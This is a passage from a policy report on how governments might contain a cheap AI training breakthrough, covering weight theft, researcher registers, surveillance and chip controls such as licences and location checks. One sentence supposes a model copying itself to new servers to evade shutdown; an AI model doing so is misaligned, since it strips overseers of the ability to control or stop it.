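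Other researchers were working on the same mathematics in public. *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*, by kjfriedo, reports that a group in Bochum, including Akshima and Eike Kiltz, posted an algorithm for the problem underlying elliptic curves in late October. *「ECDSA が破られた」は本当か*, by 菅野, discusses another paper on this kind of problem, posted on 24 November. No public evidence connects either paper to the withheld finding, and an algorithm can be faster in theory without threatening keys of the size in use. But the papers make it likely that more than two teams could find the weakness.

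Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused AI research on code-breaking at the NSA's request, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. Anthropic stopped in October and Google in November. Reuters' sources also said the NSA was considering security clearances for such work and a right to see important findings first. Anthropic and OpenAI are adding safeguards to stop customers from using their models to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Schneier expects OpenAI's pause to help "for a few months, until the open-source models catch up". Wang (2026) writes in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?* that Chinese models might find the same weakness in a few months.

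Wang also suspects that the NSA has known about the weakness since at least 2015, when it dropped P-256 but approved RSA. If so, human mathematicians failed to expose the secret for more than a decade, and it ended when AI companies started looking. This is speculation that only people with access to classified files could confirm.

The government had a good reason to announce the finding, because the users of weak encryption have to replace it. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how officials and companies struggled to announce it without causing panic or helping adversaries. Each month of secrecy lets more people switch to stronger encryption. Google's Chrome browser plans to stop trusting certificate authorities' P-256 keys in March 2027. People could not protect themselves from a training method by making a similar switch, so keeping it secret would only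 give time for more general defences. But a government would also have less need to tell the public that the method exists, and it could avoid leaving the kind of clues that Valsorda found in the NSA's list.

### Copies of the trained model

Rivals who cannot find the method may still be able to steal the model it produced. A one-terabyte file takes a little over two hours to copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, and a model that fits in the 32 GB of memory on a top gaming card takes about four minutes.

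In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of LLaMA, its language model. About a week later someone posted the weights online for anyone to download. Meta asked websites to remove the copies, but people had already saved them and were building their own versions.

A developer that keeps its model private and later agrees to delete it cannot prove that it has done so. Barnett explains that ordinary training spreads copies of the weights across many chips and saves more along the way. Even if tamper-proof logs recorded every copy, someone with access to the hardware might be able to reconstruct the weights from physical traces of the computation, such as changes in power use. The developer is best placed to do this, and may also have copied the weights before any inspector arrived.

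Inspectors can verify the destruction of nuclear weapons more easily than the deletion of model weights. After South Africa announced in 1993 that it had dismantled its six bombs, inspectors compared its production records with the enriched uranium in storage. Weights can be copied without using up anything inspectors could count, so finding one copy doesn't rule out others.

Barnett recommends that once a developer has trained a catastrophically dangerous model, governments should at least monitor the developer's chip use and watch for attempts to move the weights. If the developer has shared the weights with only a few people, the authorities might still stop them from spreading further, but they would find it very hard to verify that they had succeeded. A model able to copy itself to new servers and evade shutdown would be even harder to contain. Barnett cites a RAND report that considers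 extreme responses, such as shutting down the global internet or using electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics, and warns that even these might fail.

The value of a stolen model to a thief depends on how much hardware training requires. If the method needs a data centre, stealing the weights lets a thief skip a training run that few organisations could afford, so the weights need at least as much protection as the method. If the method runs on a desktop, anyone with the code can train a new model in weeks or months, so guarding the weights achieves little once the code has spread.

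## Tracking and employing the researchers

A court order or an export letter binds only the people it names, so a government would also want to know who else could find or repeat the method. It could then interview those people, limit their travel or hire them. How practical this is depends mostly on how many there are.

### How many people

The MIRI draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives several estimates of the number of people with AI expertise. The smallest is from David Luan, who ran Amazon's AGI research lab. He said in 2025 that there were fewer than 150 people he would trust to develop a frontier model with a huge compute budget. To estimate the technical staff of the top AI companies, Scher and colleagues counted 2,708 contributors credited on six models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3. They raised the figure to about 5,000 because companies such as Anthropic publish no comparable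 lists. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. Millions or tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge. Hugging Face, for example, had 8 million users in 2025.

If every person on a list has four interviews a year, and an interviewer does two a day for 200 days a year, each interviewer can cover 100 people.

| Group | Size | Interviewers | Where the group matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
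| Trusted to lead a frontier model | Under 150 | 2 | Data-centre scale |
| Technical staff of top companies | 5,000 | 50 | Data-centre and server scale |
| Conference attendees | 70,000 | 700 | Server scale, and desktop scale while the method is secret |
| People with basic skills | 10 million (assumed) | 100,000 | Desktop scale once working code is public |

The last row would take more than seven times as many interviewers as the FBI has special agents. The first row is cheap, but Luan was describing people he would trust with a giant budget, and skill at managing 100,000 chips is of little use to someone with one server. The conference figure is also a poor guide to who might discover the kind of brain-like algorithm Byrnes expects, because many of the potential discoverers are neuroscientists who never go to AI conferences, and many attendees are students and recruiters.

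### Registers, interviews and auditors

Under the draft treaty, each country would set up an agency to keep track of researchers working near the banned topics. It would start with a register, which could be compiled from author lists, payrolls and doctoral theses. The agency would explain to them what the rules forbid and give them a secure way to report a banned discovery made by accident. That reporting channel may be the most useful part, since none exists today.

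American and Chinese officials would then interview researchers who used to work on banned topics or who work on related ones. International nuclear inspectors already interview plant operators, and they can compare the answers with the uranium in storage. Officials asking researchers about ideas would have little to check the answers against.

False suspicions would also far outnumber correct ones. Suppose 20 of the 70,000 conference attendees are secretly doing banned work, and interviews raise suspicion about 80% of them and 2% of everyone else. The interviewers would suspect 16 guilty people and about 1,400 innocent ones. If they interviewed only the people on a register of 5,000 that included the same 20, they would suspect about 100 innocent people, few enough for investigators to manage.

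The draft lets a researcher's own government supervise the interviews, to prevent misconduct by the foreign officials. But someone in a secret state project is unlikely to confess with an official of that state in the room. Barnett notes that states may also refuse to open classified research programmes to inspectors. Even a state with no secret AI programme would then struggle to convince its rivals that it has none.

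Monitoring employment is less demanding for the researcher. The agency would check where registered researchers work and investigate when several leave their jobs at once or no longer have a visible employer. The draft also places American and Chinese auditors inside selected organisations, such as former AI laboratories and projects that are hard to distinguish from banned research. The American nuclear regulator similarly stations two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant. Inspectors would also check that training runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP use only approved methods, and would treat an unfamiliar method as evidence of banned research. These measures would not cover someone working at home on a run below 10²² FLOP.

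The draft relies on informants for those cases. It would void any contract that stops them from speaking, and member states would offer them and their families asylum and safe travel documents. During the Cold War, American law let the CIA bring in up to 100 defectors a year with their immediate families. Governments could also pay informants, though Scher and colleagues warn that this may look like paying citizens to betray their own country.

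Colleagues who know about forbidden work do not always report it. In 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. Several scientists in the United States had known of his plans, and some had tried to talk him out of them, but none had warned the public. A Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison.

### Weapons scientists after 1945 and 1991

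Governments have also dealt with dangerous knowledge by capturing or hiring the people who have it. From late 1943 the Alsos mission, an American unit with British help, followed the Allied armies across Europe looking for German nuclear scientists. In Strasbourg in November 1944 it found papers showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The following spring it captured Werner Heisenberg, Otto Hahn and several of their colleagues. Britain held ten of the captured scientists in a country house for about six months and recorded their conversations with hidden microphones.

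Alsos kept those ten out of Soviet hands, but Soviet officials recruited others, including Nikolaus Riehl, whose team helped the Soviet Union make pure uranium metal. The mission also had advantages that a government dealing with AI researchers would lack. It was looking for a few dozen people whose names it knew, in territory that Allied soldiers occupied.

Operation Paperclip employed researchers instead of detaining them. It brought about 1,600 German scientists, engineers and technicians to the United States, among them the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun, whose team later designed the Saturn V moon rocket. President Truman had excluded active Nazis, but officials rewrote some files to get around the ban. Scher and colleagues cite Paperclip as a precedent for controlling researchers by paying them well. The operation recruited successfully but did not keep German expertise from the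 Soviet Union, which took more than 2,000 German specialists in October 1946, most of them by force, and launched a satellite before the United States did.

The International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) is the closest precedent for paying people not to spread what they know. The United States, Russia, Japan and the European Union founded it in 1992, when the Soviet collapse had left tens of thousands of scientists without an adequate income. It gave weapons scientists grants for civilian research so they would not sell their skills abroad. According to the National Research Council's *The Unique U.S.-Russian Relationship in Biological Science and Biotechnology* (2013), the centre had spent more than $860 million on about 2,760 projects since 1994. About 74,000 people took part, an average of less than $12,000 each over 18 years.

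Alessi and Lehman (1998), in *Science in the Pursuit of Peace*, judged that the centre had kept thousands of weapons scientists at home doing peaceful work. It is hard to know how many would otherwise have left. The best evidence is a survey of more than 600 Russian scientists by Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber, described in the Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?* Of the scientists who had received Western grants, 12% said they would consider working in Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea, compared with 25% of the others.

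The gap is large, but the grants may not explain all of it. Scientists who win grants probably are more successful and have better prospects at home than those who don't. The ISTC programme paid for the survey. Russia's atomic energy ministry refused access to its institutes, so the survey missed the people who knew most about nuclear weapons. Respondents were also describing what they might do, and a scientist who would consider a job in North Korea may never get an offer.

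A sister programme run by the US Energy Department shows how such money can reach the wrong people. The department claimed to have engaged more than 16,770 scientists. In 2007 GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, examined projects involving about 6,450 of them and found that more than half did not claim any weapons experience. The programme was meant to wind down the weapons workforce, but the auditors also found that its money had helped weapons institutes to hire younger scientists, a finding the House Committee on Homeland Security highlighted.

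Governments could afford to pay the smaller groups of AI researchers to stop, though the cost per person would be high. At an assumed $1 million a year each, the 5,000 staff of the top companies would cost $5 billion a year, far less than the industry spends on data centres. Paying 70,000 people $300,000 each would cost $21 billion. Paying 10 million people even $50,000 each would cost $500 billion, and the offer would attract millions more to learn the skill. To avoid the mistake of the Energy Department's programme, a government would have to finalise the list of eligible people before announcing the money.

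Paying researchers to take civilian jobs is also less effective when their work needs only a desktop computer. A bomb designer who takes a civilian job loses access to plutonium and test sites, but an AI researcher who does so still has a computer at home. Employing researchers in a state laboratory would give officials more control over the researchers' working hours, but a government that hired hundreds of well-known people at once would alert its rivals.

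### China's travel limits

China has already begun restricting the movement of its AI researchers, though to protect its technology rather than to stop dangerous research. In early 2025 the Taipei Times, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. The officials feared that travellers would reveal secrets or that American authorities would detain them as bargaining chips. According to Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Authorities Instruct AI Entrepreneurs to Avoid Visiting the US*, people who travelled anyway had to report in detail on whom they met.

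The advice became a requirement for some people in 2026. Bloomberg's *China said to expand travel curbs to top AI talent* reported in May that selected founders, researchers and executives at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed official approval before going abroad. China had long applied such rules to nuclear scientists and managers of state companies, but officials now choose people for their importance to the country, whatever their rank or employer. *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026) recounts a September Bloomberg report that the spouses and children of some of these people also needed approval, even for short trips. Neither Bloomberg report described a complete ban.

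Both reports rely on anonymous sources, and Reuters could not immediately verify the first (*China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek*, 2026). But a public regulation that took effect on 15 September lets officials bar citizens from leaving if they have broken certain export-control or technology rules (Zhou, *China's new exit and entry regulation*, 2026). Chong Ja Ian, a Singapore political scientist, thinks officials can easily stretch the regulation's vague terms (AFP, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026).

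A travel limit can stop a foreign company from hiring a researcher, or a foreign agency from questioning one, but the researcher could still send the idea by email. The limit is therefore most useful when a copier needs the researcher's experience as well as the idea, which is more likely at data-centre scale than on a desktop. Travel limits may also drive people away. Bloomberg notes that ambitious engineers may decide to leave China earlier in their careers, before anyone thinks them worth restricting. *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026) quotes Damien Ma, who directs the think tank Carnegie China, making a similar point about keeping talent: "carrots are more important than sticks."

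Democracies have weaker versions of the same power. In 1981 the US Supreme Court let the State Department revoke the passport of Philip Agee, a former CIA officer who was exposing American agents abroad. In 2022 the Commerce Department restricted Americans from helping to make advanced chips in China, which forced some engineers there to choose between their jobs and their American citizenship or residence. An order barring a researcher from leaving the country because of an idea they might have would be much harder to defend in court than either of these measures.

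### Byrnes's objection and MIRI's reply

Byrnes doubts that any of this would reach the right people. In *Foom & Doom 1* he calls regulating researchers who publish their toy models online "a hell of an ask". He adds that nearly everyone he can think of who is trying to replace language models with something more powerful already describes the work as safety research on controllability, robustness or interpretability. He thinks most of them are sincere but mistaken, and expects them to convince regulators too. If he is right, interviews would fail even with honest researchers, because interviewers would be checking for lies and these researchers believe they are doing safety research.

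Scher and colleagues reply that most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs, so a ban that made the work disreputable and cut off its funding and publication would deter most of them. They point to the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on voluntary limits for experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. But those biologists were protecting themselves and their neighbours from germs in their own laboratories. Most of their field also depended on a few public funders, whereas an AI researcher with a gaming card does not need a grant.

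In the previous section's model of rediscovery, the expected wait for one of 2,000 teams to find a desktop-scale method was three months. If a ban deterred 90% of them, the expected wait would be 2.5 years, and if it deterred 99%, 25 years. Those who carried on would also lose the published work of those who stopped, which would slow them down. But they would include the most determined people and any team that a government was secretly supporting.

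This kind of deterrence is much less effective after working code is public. If 500,000 people would otherwise train the model, stopping 99% still leaves 5,000. Scher and colleagues also concede that an intelligence agency might miss a few people developing a different kind of AI on ordinary computers.

Byrnes objects mainly because he doubts that governments would ever pass such rules, while MIRI describes what the rules could do if passed. A confirmed breakthrough might well create the political will to pass them, but by then the people the rules are meant to deter would know that the method exists.

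### Policing everyone

If a published method let anyone with a desktop cause a catastrophe, registering researchers would not be enough, and a government would have to watch the whole population. The philosopher Nick Bostrom examined this case in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been beneficial or mixed, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. As an example, he imagines that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Among billions of people, a few would want to use it, and ordinary police, who mostly act after a crime, could not stop them all.

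Bostrom's possible remedies include extremely effective preventive policing, or stopping people before they act. He sketches a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software continuously interprets the recordings and passes anything suspicious to a human officer, who can speak to the wearer or send a police unit. He calculated that if this cost about $140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1% of global output. At today's population, the total would be about $1.1 trillion a year.

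Cameras would be poor at detecting AI training, because a person training a model looks much like a person playing a game. The system would need to monitor what every capable computer was calculating. It would have to cover every country, since a single country outside it could host everyone who wanted to avoid monitoring. Bostrom therefore pairs preventive policing with effective global governance.

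Even a very accurate system would harm many innocent people. If it monitored 10 million owners of fast gaming cards and wrongly accused one in 1,000 of them each year, the police would search the homes of 10,000 innocent people a year. People who knew software was reading their work would also avoid lawful research and political activity. Courts have resisted much milder schemes. In 2014 the EU's highest court struck down a law that made telephone and internet companies keep records of everyone's communications, partly because it covered people with no link to serious crime.

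The most serious objection is that a government able to stop any crime before it happens could also stop any opposition, and might never lose power. East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 full-time staff for 16 million people, and their surveillance did not save the state in 1989. A system run by software might leave fewer gaps. Bostrom acknowledges the danger and writes that building the capacity for such control is risky even if nobody intends to use it. He claims only that the world is badly prepared for a black ball, not that one exists.

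The surveillance would make permanent dictatorship, itself a catastrophe, more likely. Someone who expects the method to cause human extinction and sees no possible defence could still think it justified, but should not if they see only a moderate chance of a lesser catastrophe.

### Researchers who are not people

All of these measures depend on people doing the research. Barnett warns that restrictions on human researchers would be far less effective if AI systems could automate AI research. In under four days, OpenAI's agents working on the Navier–Stokes problem put in as many hours as 440 people work in a year. Monitoring registered researchers for job changes, travel or a halt in publishing would not have detected that work.

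Agents also increase the number of people worth watching. The earlier estimate of 500 attempts to repeat a desktop-scale method from a description assumed that one card owner in 1,000 had the skill. If agents supply the skill for one owner in ten, the number of attempts rises to 50,000, and most of those people would have no connection to AI conferences or laboratories.

An agency could respond by watching the companies that rent out AI agents, which know their customers and can keep records of what the agents do. An auditor at one of these companies could search the records for work on training methods, which would probably reveal more than interviewing the customers. But a student's coursework on training a small model involves many of the same requests as a dangerous project, so the auditor, like the interviewers, would risk suspecting innocent people. And if someone runs an open model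 on a private server, no company has records to search.

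## Controls on chips already in use

A government that cannot watch everyone who might use the method could try to control the computers instead. A hardware-enabled mechanism is a feature in or on a chip that reports or limits where and how people use the chip. Most proposals assume that the manufacturer builds it in before sale, but a method that needs little compute would run on chips that people already own. How much a government can change a chip after sale depends mostly on who has it.

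| Group | Who can make the change | What a state could do |
|---|---|---|
| Chips not yet made | A few chip designers and factories | Require any feature, after years of development |
| Chips in large clouds | Known companies that control every machine remotely | Order them to check, limit or refuse customers within hours or days |
| Chips in small private clusters | Universities, hospitals, firms | Find the owner, then compel an update, an inspection or a sale |
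| Gaming cards | Millions of people, mostly unrecorded | Almost nothing |

If the installed base grows 2.5-fold a year and every chip made from today carries a control, chips without one would make up less than 3% of the total after four years. But today's chips, perhaps 50 million H100-equivalents, would still exist, apart from those that had worn out. Their shrinking share would make it harder for a rival to match the largest companies using only uncontrolled chips, but someone who needs just 19 H100s could still avoid the controls if that many uncontrolled ones were for sale.

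### Location checks

A location check uses the time a signal takes to travel. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built in and sends it back. The random number is different each time, so nobody can record an old answer and replay it. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so

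maximum distance = 300 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

Suppose an exporter ships chips to a data centre in southern Malaysia, and a server in nearby Singapore checks their location by timing their replies. A reply within two milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 300 kilometres from the server. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there could not reply in under 17 milliseconds. A slow reply proves much less, because the chip might have moved or the network might be busy.

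The method needs software and a chip with a protected signing key, which Nvidia's data-centre chips have had since the H100. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 hardware controls, cites an estimate that several dozen servers would be enough, at a cost below $1 million over several years. Someone who extracted a chip's key could defeat the check by answering from another place.

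Location checks help to enforce export controls, which are based on the idea that the danger comes from particular countries. They are much less useful when anyone with a few servers could be dangerous. For example, they would not catch a university in Leeds training a model with the forbidden method, because its chips would be where they are supposed to be.

### Signed reports

A chip can also produce a signed report on its own condition. An H100 has keys fused into it at manufacture that identify it, and it starts only if its firmware (the stored software that controls the hardware) has a valid signature. Software on the server's main processor can then check the chip's signed report. Customers can already use this to confirm that a rented chip is genuine and has not been altered.

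A regulator would want to know what a chip is computing. Under one proposal, the chip would save copies of the model's weights at intervals during training, reduce each copy to a short fingerprint, and store the fingerprints where the owner can't change them. An inspector would later ask the developer for the training record, repeat a randomly chosen stretch of the training, and check that the result matches the stored fingerprint. Ansari classes this as needing research. He reports that the protected mode on current chips doesn't cover many chips working together, which rules it out for large training runs. This would matter less after a breakthrough, because a training run might then fit on one chip.

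The reports would be harder to interpret, though, because inspectors could recognise a new learning algorithm only if they already knew what it looked like. Otherwise they would have to treat every unfamiliar program as suspect, and researchers write such programs every day.

### Licences and switches

A chip with an expiring licence stops working properly unless somebody renews the licence. To renew it, the chip generates a random number, the owner sends the number to the licensing authority, and the authority returns a signed licence for a set amount of use. The chip checks the signature, adds that amount to its allowance and deducts from the allowance as it works. In a scheme from the research organisation RAND that Ansari describes, a chip slows to 1% of its normal speed when its licence runs out. At that speed, a 10²² FLOP run that normally takes sixteen H100s seven days would take almost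 two years. Intel already sells server processors with features that stay locked until the customer pays.

A chip with a remote off-switch keeps running until it receives a command to stop, so an owner could defeat a simple version by unplugging the network cable. Most serious designs use licences instead, because a licence still runs out on a disconnected chip.

James Petrie, who researches chip security, has designed a licence check that would be hard to remove. It spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each controlling a circuit that the chip needs. A block takes fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use at most 400 million, or half a per cent of the 80 billion on an H100. The blocks would have to be built into new chips. A firmware version could be installed on existing chips, but an owner could avoid the check by keeping the old firmware.

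A licence's compute allowance is also hard to set low enough to prevent training. A run at the lifetime-of-learning estimate takes about 84,000 chip-hours, which 16 chips in ordinary use get through in about seven months. Any allowance large enough for a hospital's research group is therefore large enough to train the model. The authority would have to ask what each customer was doing before renewing a licence, so it would again have to inspect people's work.

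Whoever controls the licences could also shut down other countries' computers, which Ansari thinks many states would find unacceptable. One answer is to require a majority of governments to approve a shutdown, though nobody has worked out the details. Nvidia opposed the whole idea in August 2025. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025) reports that the company denied its products contain off-switches or secret backdoors, and argued that adding them would give hackers a way in. That worry is reasonable for a secret feature that one company controls, but it applies less to a published design that outsiders have examined. Even a secure licence system could have an outage that stops a lot of legitimate work.

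### Limits on links

Large training runs need chips to exchange data quickly. One proposal would let a chip communicate at full speed only with a fixed group of others, called a pod, and limit it to less than one gigabyte per second with everything else. An H100's fast links carry about 900 gigabytes per second. No chip has such a limit, and Ansari rates it as speculative. Researchers are also finding ways to train with less communication, and start-ups have trained models with up to ten billion weights over ordinary internet connections between continents.

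The limit would fail sooner after a breakthrough. If a pod held 256 chips, its owner could complete a run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in under six months without sending anything outside the pod. A pod small enough to prevent that would be too small for much ordinary business use.

The table gives what each mechanism would need and what it could enforce.

| Mechanism | What it needs | Data-centre scale | Server scale | Desktop scale |
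|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location check | Software, on chips with a protected key | Shows whether large shipments stayed in permitted countries | Finds some smuggled servers, ignores lawful owners | None |
| Signed report | Firmware for identity, probably new silicon for a trustworthy record of work | Could verify declared training runs | Could do so only for owners already on a register | None |
| Expiring licence | New silicon, or firmware if the owner cooperates | Could stop a run by refusing renewal | Could stop known chips, at a high cost to ordinary users | None on existing cards |
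| Link limit | New silicon | Would hinder some large runs | None if the run fits in one pod | None |
| Seals, cameras and network monitors | Physical access | Practical at a few hundred sites | Possible at tracked sites, with many inspectors | Impractical |

### How long the mechanisms would take

According to published estimates, developing mechanisms that could withstand covert tampering by a state would take two to five years. Adding controls to chips that a government already tracks might take one to two. Ansari's April 2026 survey repeats an older estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop a mechanism, and that it would take another four years for enough chips in use to have it, for a total of five and a half to eight years. In the rediscovery model described earlier, a server-scale secret lasted six months on average, so a mechanism that a government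 ordered after the discovery would arrive far too late.

The most ambitious design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. It seals the AI chip in an enclosure with a separate security processor, which checks the chip's instructions and data against rules that the parties can update. If someone opens the enclosure, the device erases its secrets or permanently disables the chip. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned a study of the idea. In one part, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) expect the first versions to be improvised on particular chips. Existing commercial security would probably be too weak for rival states to rely on, because chip companies hurry new products to market and few buyers can judge their security.

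Open-source designs for security processors exist, and an H100 already has several of the parts a flexHEG needs. But Ansari rates the complete flexHEG as a plausible idea without a working prototype. He relied on published work, so he could have missed a secret or very recent prototype.

Rival governments would also need to trust a device that either of them might have weakened on purpose. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two blocs could each supply a security processor, and the device would lock if the two processors' outputs differed. In their illustration, this raises the added cost from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost.

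Their inspection plan shows that these systems are much easier to defend when a cheat needs many chips. Inspectors would take apart one finished device in every 1,000, chosen at random. If a cheat has secretly altered n devices, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. That is 63% for 1,000 altered devices but only about 2% for 19, which would be enough for the lifetime run. To have about a 63% chance of catching the smaller cheat, inspectors would have to destroy one device in 20.

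Aarne and Petrie accept that malicious people could probably still obtain small amounts of unregistered compute. They expect the system to work anyway, because the most powerful models need far more. A compute-cheap breakthrough would make that assumption false.

### Adding controls after the sale

A manufacturer can send new firmware to chips already sold, and an inspector can put seals, cameras and network monitors around the server. Firmware is quicker, but the owner can decline it, and the chip will keep running for years on the old version. A law could require the update, and companies with customers and auditors would mostly comply, but a group that intended to break the law could keep its servers offline.

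The security behind the firmware is also immature. Intel's protected mode for processors, introduced in 2015, had a series of serious flaws. In October 2025 academic researchers extracted secret keys from newer Intel and AMD server processors. They needed less than $1,000 of equipment and physical access to the machines, which an owner always has. Ansari therefore suggests aiming for devices that show evidence of tampering, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, instead of devices that nobody can break, but this works only if inspectors check them.

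Smaller owners outside China hold 4 million H100-equivalents, which would make 250,000 clusters of 16. If a team of two fitted seals and monitors to one cluster a day for 200 days a year, 2,500 inspectors could cover them all in a year. But the inspectors would first have to know where the chips are, and sales records list only the first buyer, who may have resold them.

Scher and colleagues propose to find chips by combining sales records, compulsory reporting, power data, informants and surprise inspections. These methods could realistically find a large cluster, but finding two servers in a back room would be much harder. Governments may also hide chips from each other. Barnett warns that states expecting a ban might stockpile hardware, and that few would let foreign inspectors near the chips in their military data centres.

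### Orders to cloud companies

Governments could best control chips already in use through cloud companies. Five American companies own most of the world's AI compute, and they can suspend a customer remotely in minutes. They already record who rents which chips, for how long, and how much power and network capacity each job uses. A government could order them to hand over these records, refuse certain customers, or report any job that appears to use the new method.

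The hard part of controlling chips already in use is recognising which jobs to restrict. Software trained on data from a computing cluster at MIT identified AI training with 95% accuracy, using signals such as power draw and network traffic. But the test covered ordinary users who weren't hiding anything, and the software detected only that someone was training a model, which many customers do lawfully. A few companies also rent out chips in a protected mode that prevents the cloud company from seeing the customer's code. Hospitals and banks value that privacy, but a government that wanted to inspect jobs might have to forbid it.

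Identity checks avoid some of these problems. Under know-your-customer rules, like those for banks, a cloud company would have to verify who a customer is, who ultimately owns the business, and how the customer plans to use the chips. President Biden's 2023 order, since revoked, included such checks for foreign customers. It also made cloud companies report clusters above 10²⁰ operations per second, which is about 50,000 H100s in 8-bit arithmetic and more than 2,000 times the capacity of 19 H100s.

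A lower reporting threshold could work for server-scale runs. Cloud companies could add up each customer's chip-hours and warn the authorities when the total reaches some fraction of what a dangerous run needs. The lifetime run's 84,000 chip-hours would stand out for a new customer with no obvious business, unless the customer split the run among ten companies that didn't share records. But Byrnes's estimate for a desktop-scale method is only about 700 chip-hours, which a student might use on a thesis. A customer whom American companies turn away can also rent chips abroad or buy a server.

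### Registration, purchase and seizure

A government could require every owner of more than, say, eight H100-equivalents to register them, as many countries do with guns. Honest owners would mostly register. Inspectors could use the list to decide which sites to visit. Owning an unregistered cluster would become an offence, and police could act on it without having to prove what the owner was computing. Owners would need several months to comply, so registration is far more useful if it exists before the breakthrough.

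Governments could plausibly buy the hardware, though it would be expensive. At an assumed $20,000 per H100-equivalent, the 4 million held by smaller owners worldwide would cost $80 billion. Each government would pay for the chips in its own territory, and could also give former owners time on monitored cloud machines to soften the loss.

Seizing chips would be faster, but American law makes it difficult. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from taking over steel mills during the Korean War, because Congress had not authorised it. The Constitution also requires fair payment for property the government takes. A government would therefore want a law passed in advance that said when it could take chips and how it would set the price.

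Buybacks miss the owners who least want to cooperate, and the authorities may not know how many of them there are. After the Christchurch mosque shootings in 2019, New Zealand banned most semi-automatic weapons and bought back roughly 60,000 guns for about NZ$100 million. Estimates of how many of the banned guns people had owned ranged from about 55,000 to 240,000, so the programme may have collected nearly all of them or only a quarter.

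### Why gaming cards are out of reach

Gaming cards are harder to control than guns. Owners have never needed a licence for one, shops keep no useful list of buyers, and people resell the cards online. Nvidia's gaming cards also lack the protected mode of its data-centre chips, so they can't produce reports that a regulator could trust.

Nvidia has tried to limit what people do with its chips. In February 2021 it released the RTX 3060 with a feature that halved the card's speed when it detected mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, to keep the cards available for gamers. In March it accidentally published a test version of its software that lifted the limit, and by May 2022 miners had software that removed it completely from later cards.

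That limiter had two advantages that a limit on AI training would lack. Nvidia designed it into new cards, and it only had to detect one unchanging program. Nobody can write a rule to detect a training method before knowing how it works. Limiting the arithmetic used in training would also affect games, which now use the same kind of arithmetic to sharpen their images with neural networks. If Nvidia sent out an update after the discovery, it would mainly reach people who update their cards to play new games, and someone who wanted to train a model would avoid it.

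A buyback would fail for a similar reason. About 10 million cards could each finish Byrnes's run within six months. Buying them all at $1,000 each would cost $10 billion, and if 90% of owners sold, one million cards would remain with the owners most determined to keep them. Aarne and Petrie think an international system could probably exempt consumer cards. That is sensible while dangerous models need data centres, but if a desktop computer were enough, the exemption would cover the machines that could train them.

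### American rules in December 2026

Current American policy aims to keep advanced chips out of China. The Commerce Department's rule of 19 November has two main parts, according to Morrison Foerster. Data centres now need a licence to use advanced chips if they provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for companies headquartered in America. The department's export-control agency, BIS (2026), says the aim is to stop companies from getting round the limits on shipments by renting chips in third countries.

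The rule is relevant to a breakthrough because it controls how people use chips after sale, but it applies only to particular customers. It does not cover a group in Canada, and a Chinese group's rental of 19 chips might well not count as "significant".

The Chip Security Act would require exported advanced chips to have a mechanism for verifying whether someone has illegally diverted them. The version that a House committee passed in March, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Secretary a year to impose this requirement. The mechanism could be signals that test a chip's location, or periodic on-site audits. Rehman, a blogger who says she has no legal experience, objects that "periodic" does not mean unannounced, so a dishonest owner could move chips before the auditors arrived. Her objection is sound, and nuclear inspectors use short-notice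 visits for this reason. The bill covers only chips that companies export or move abroad, so it would not apply to a cluster in Texas.

In March the industry's trade association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said that engineers from Nvidia, a member of the association, had told him privately that they could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). The engineers put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

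The bill is one of three on chips that may be added to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Another of the three would stop Nvidia from selling Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the bills needed before joining the package, and the text was due within days, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress had not yet voted on the package.

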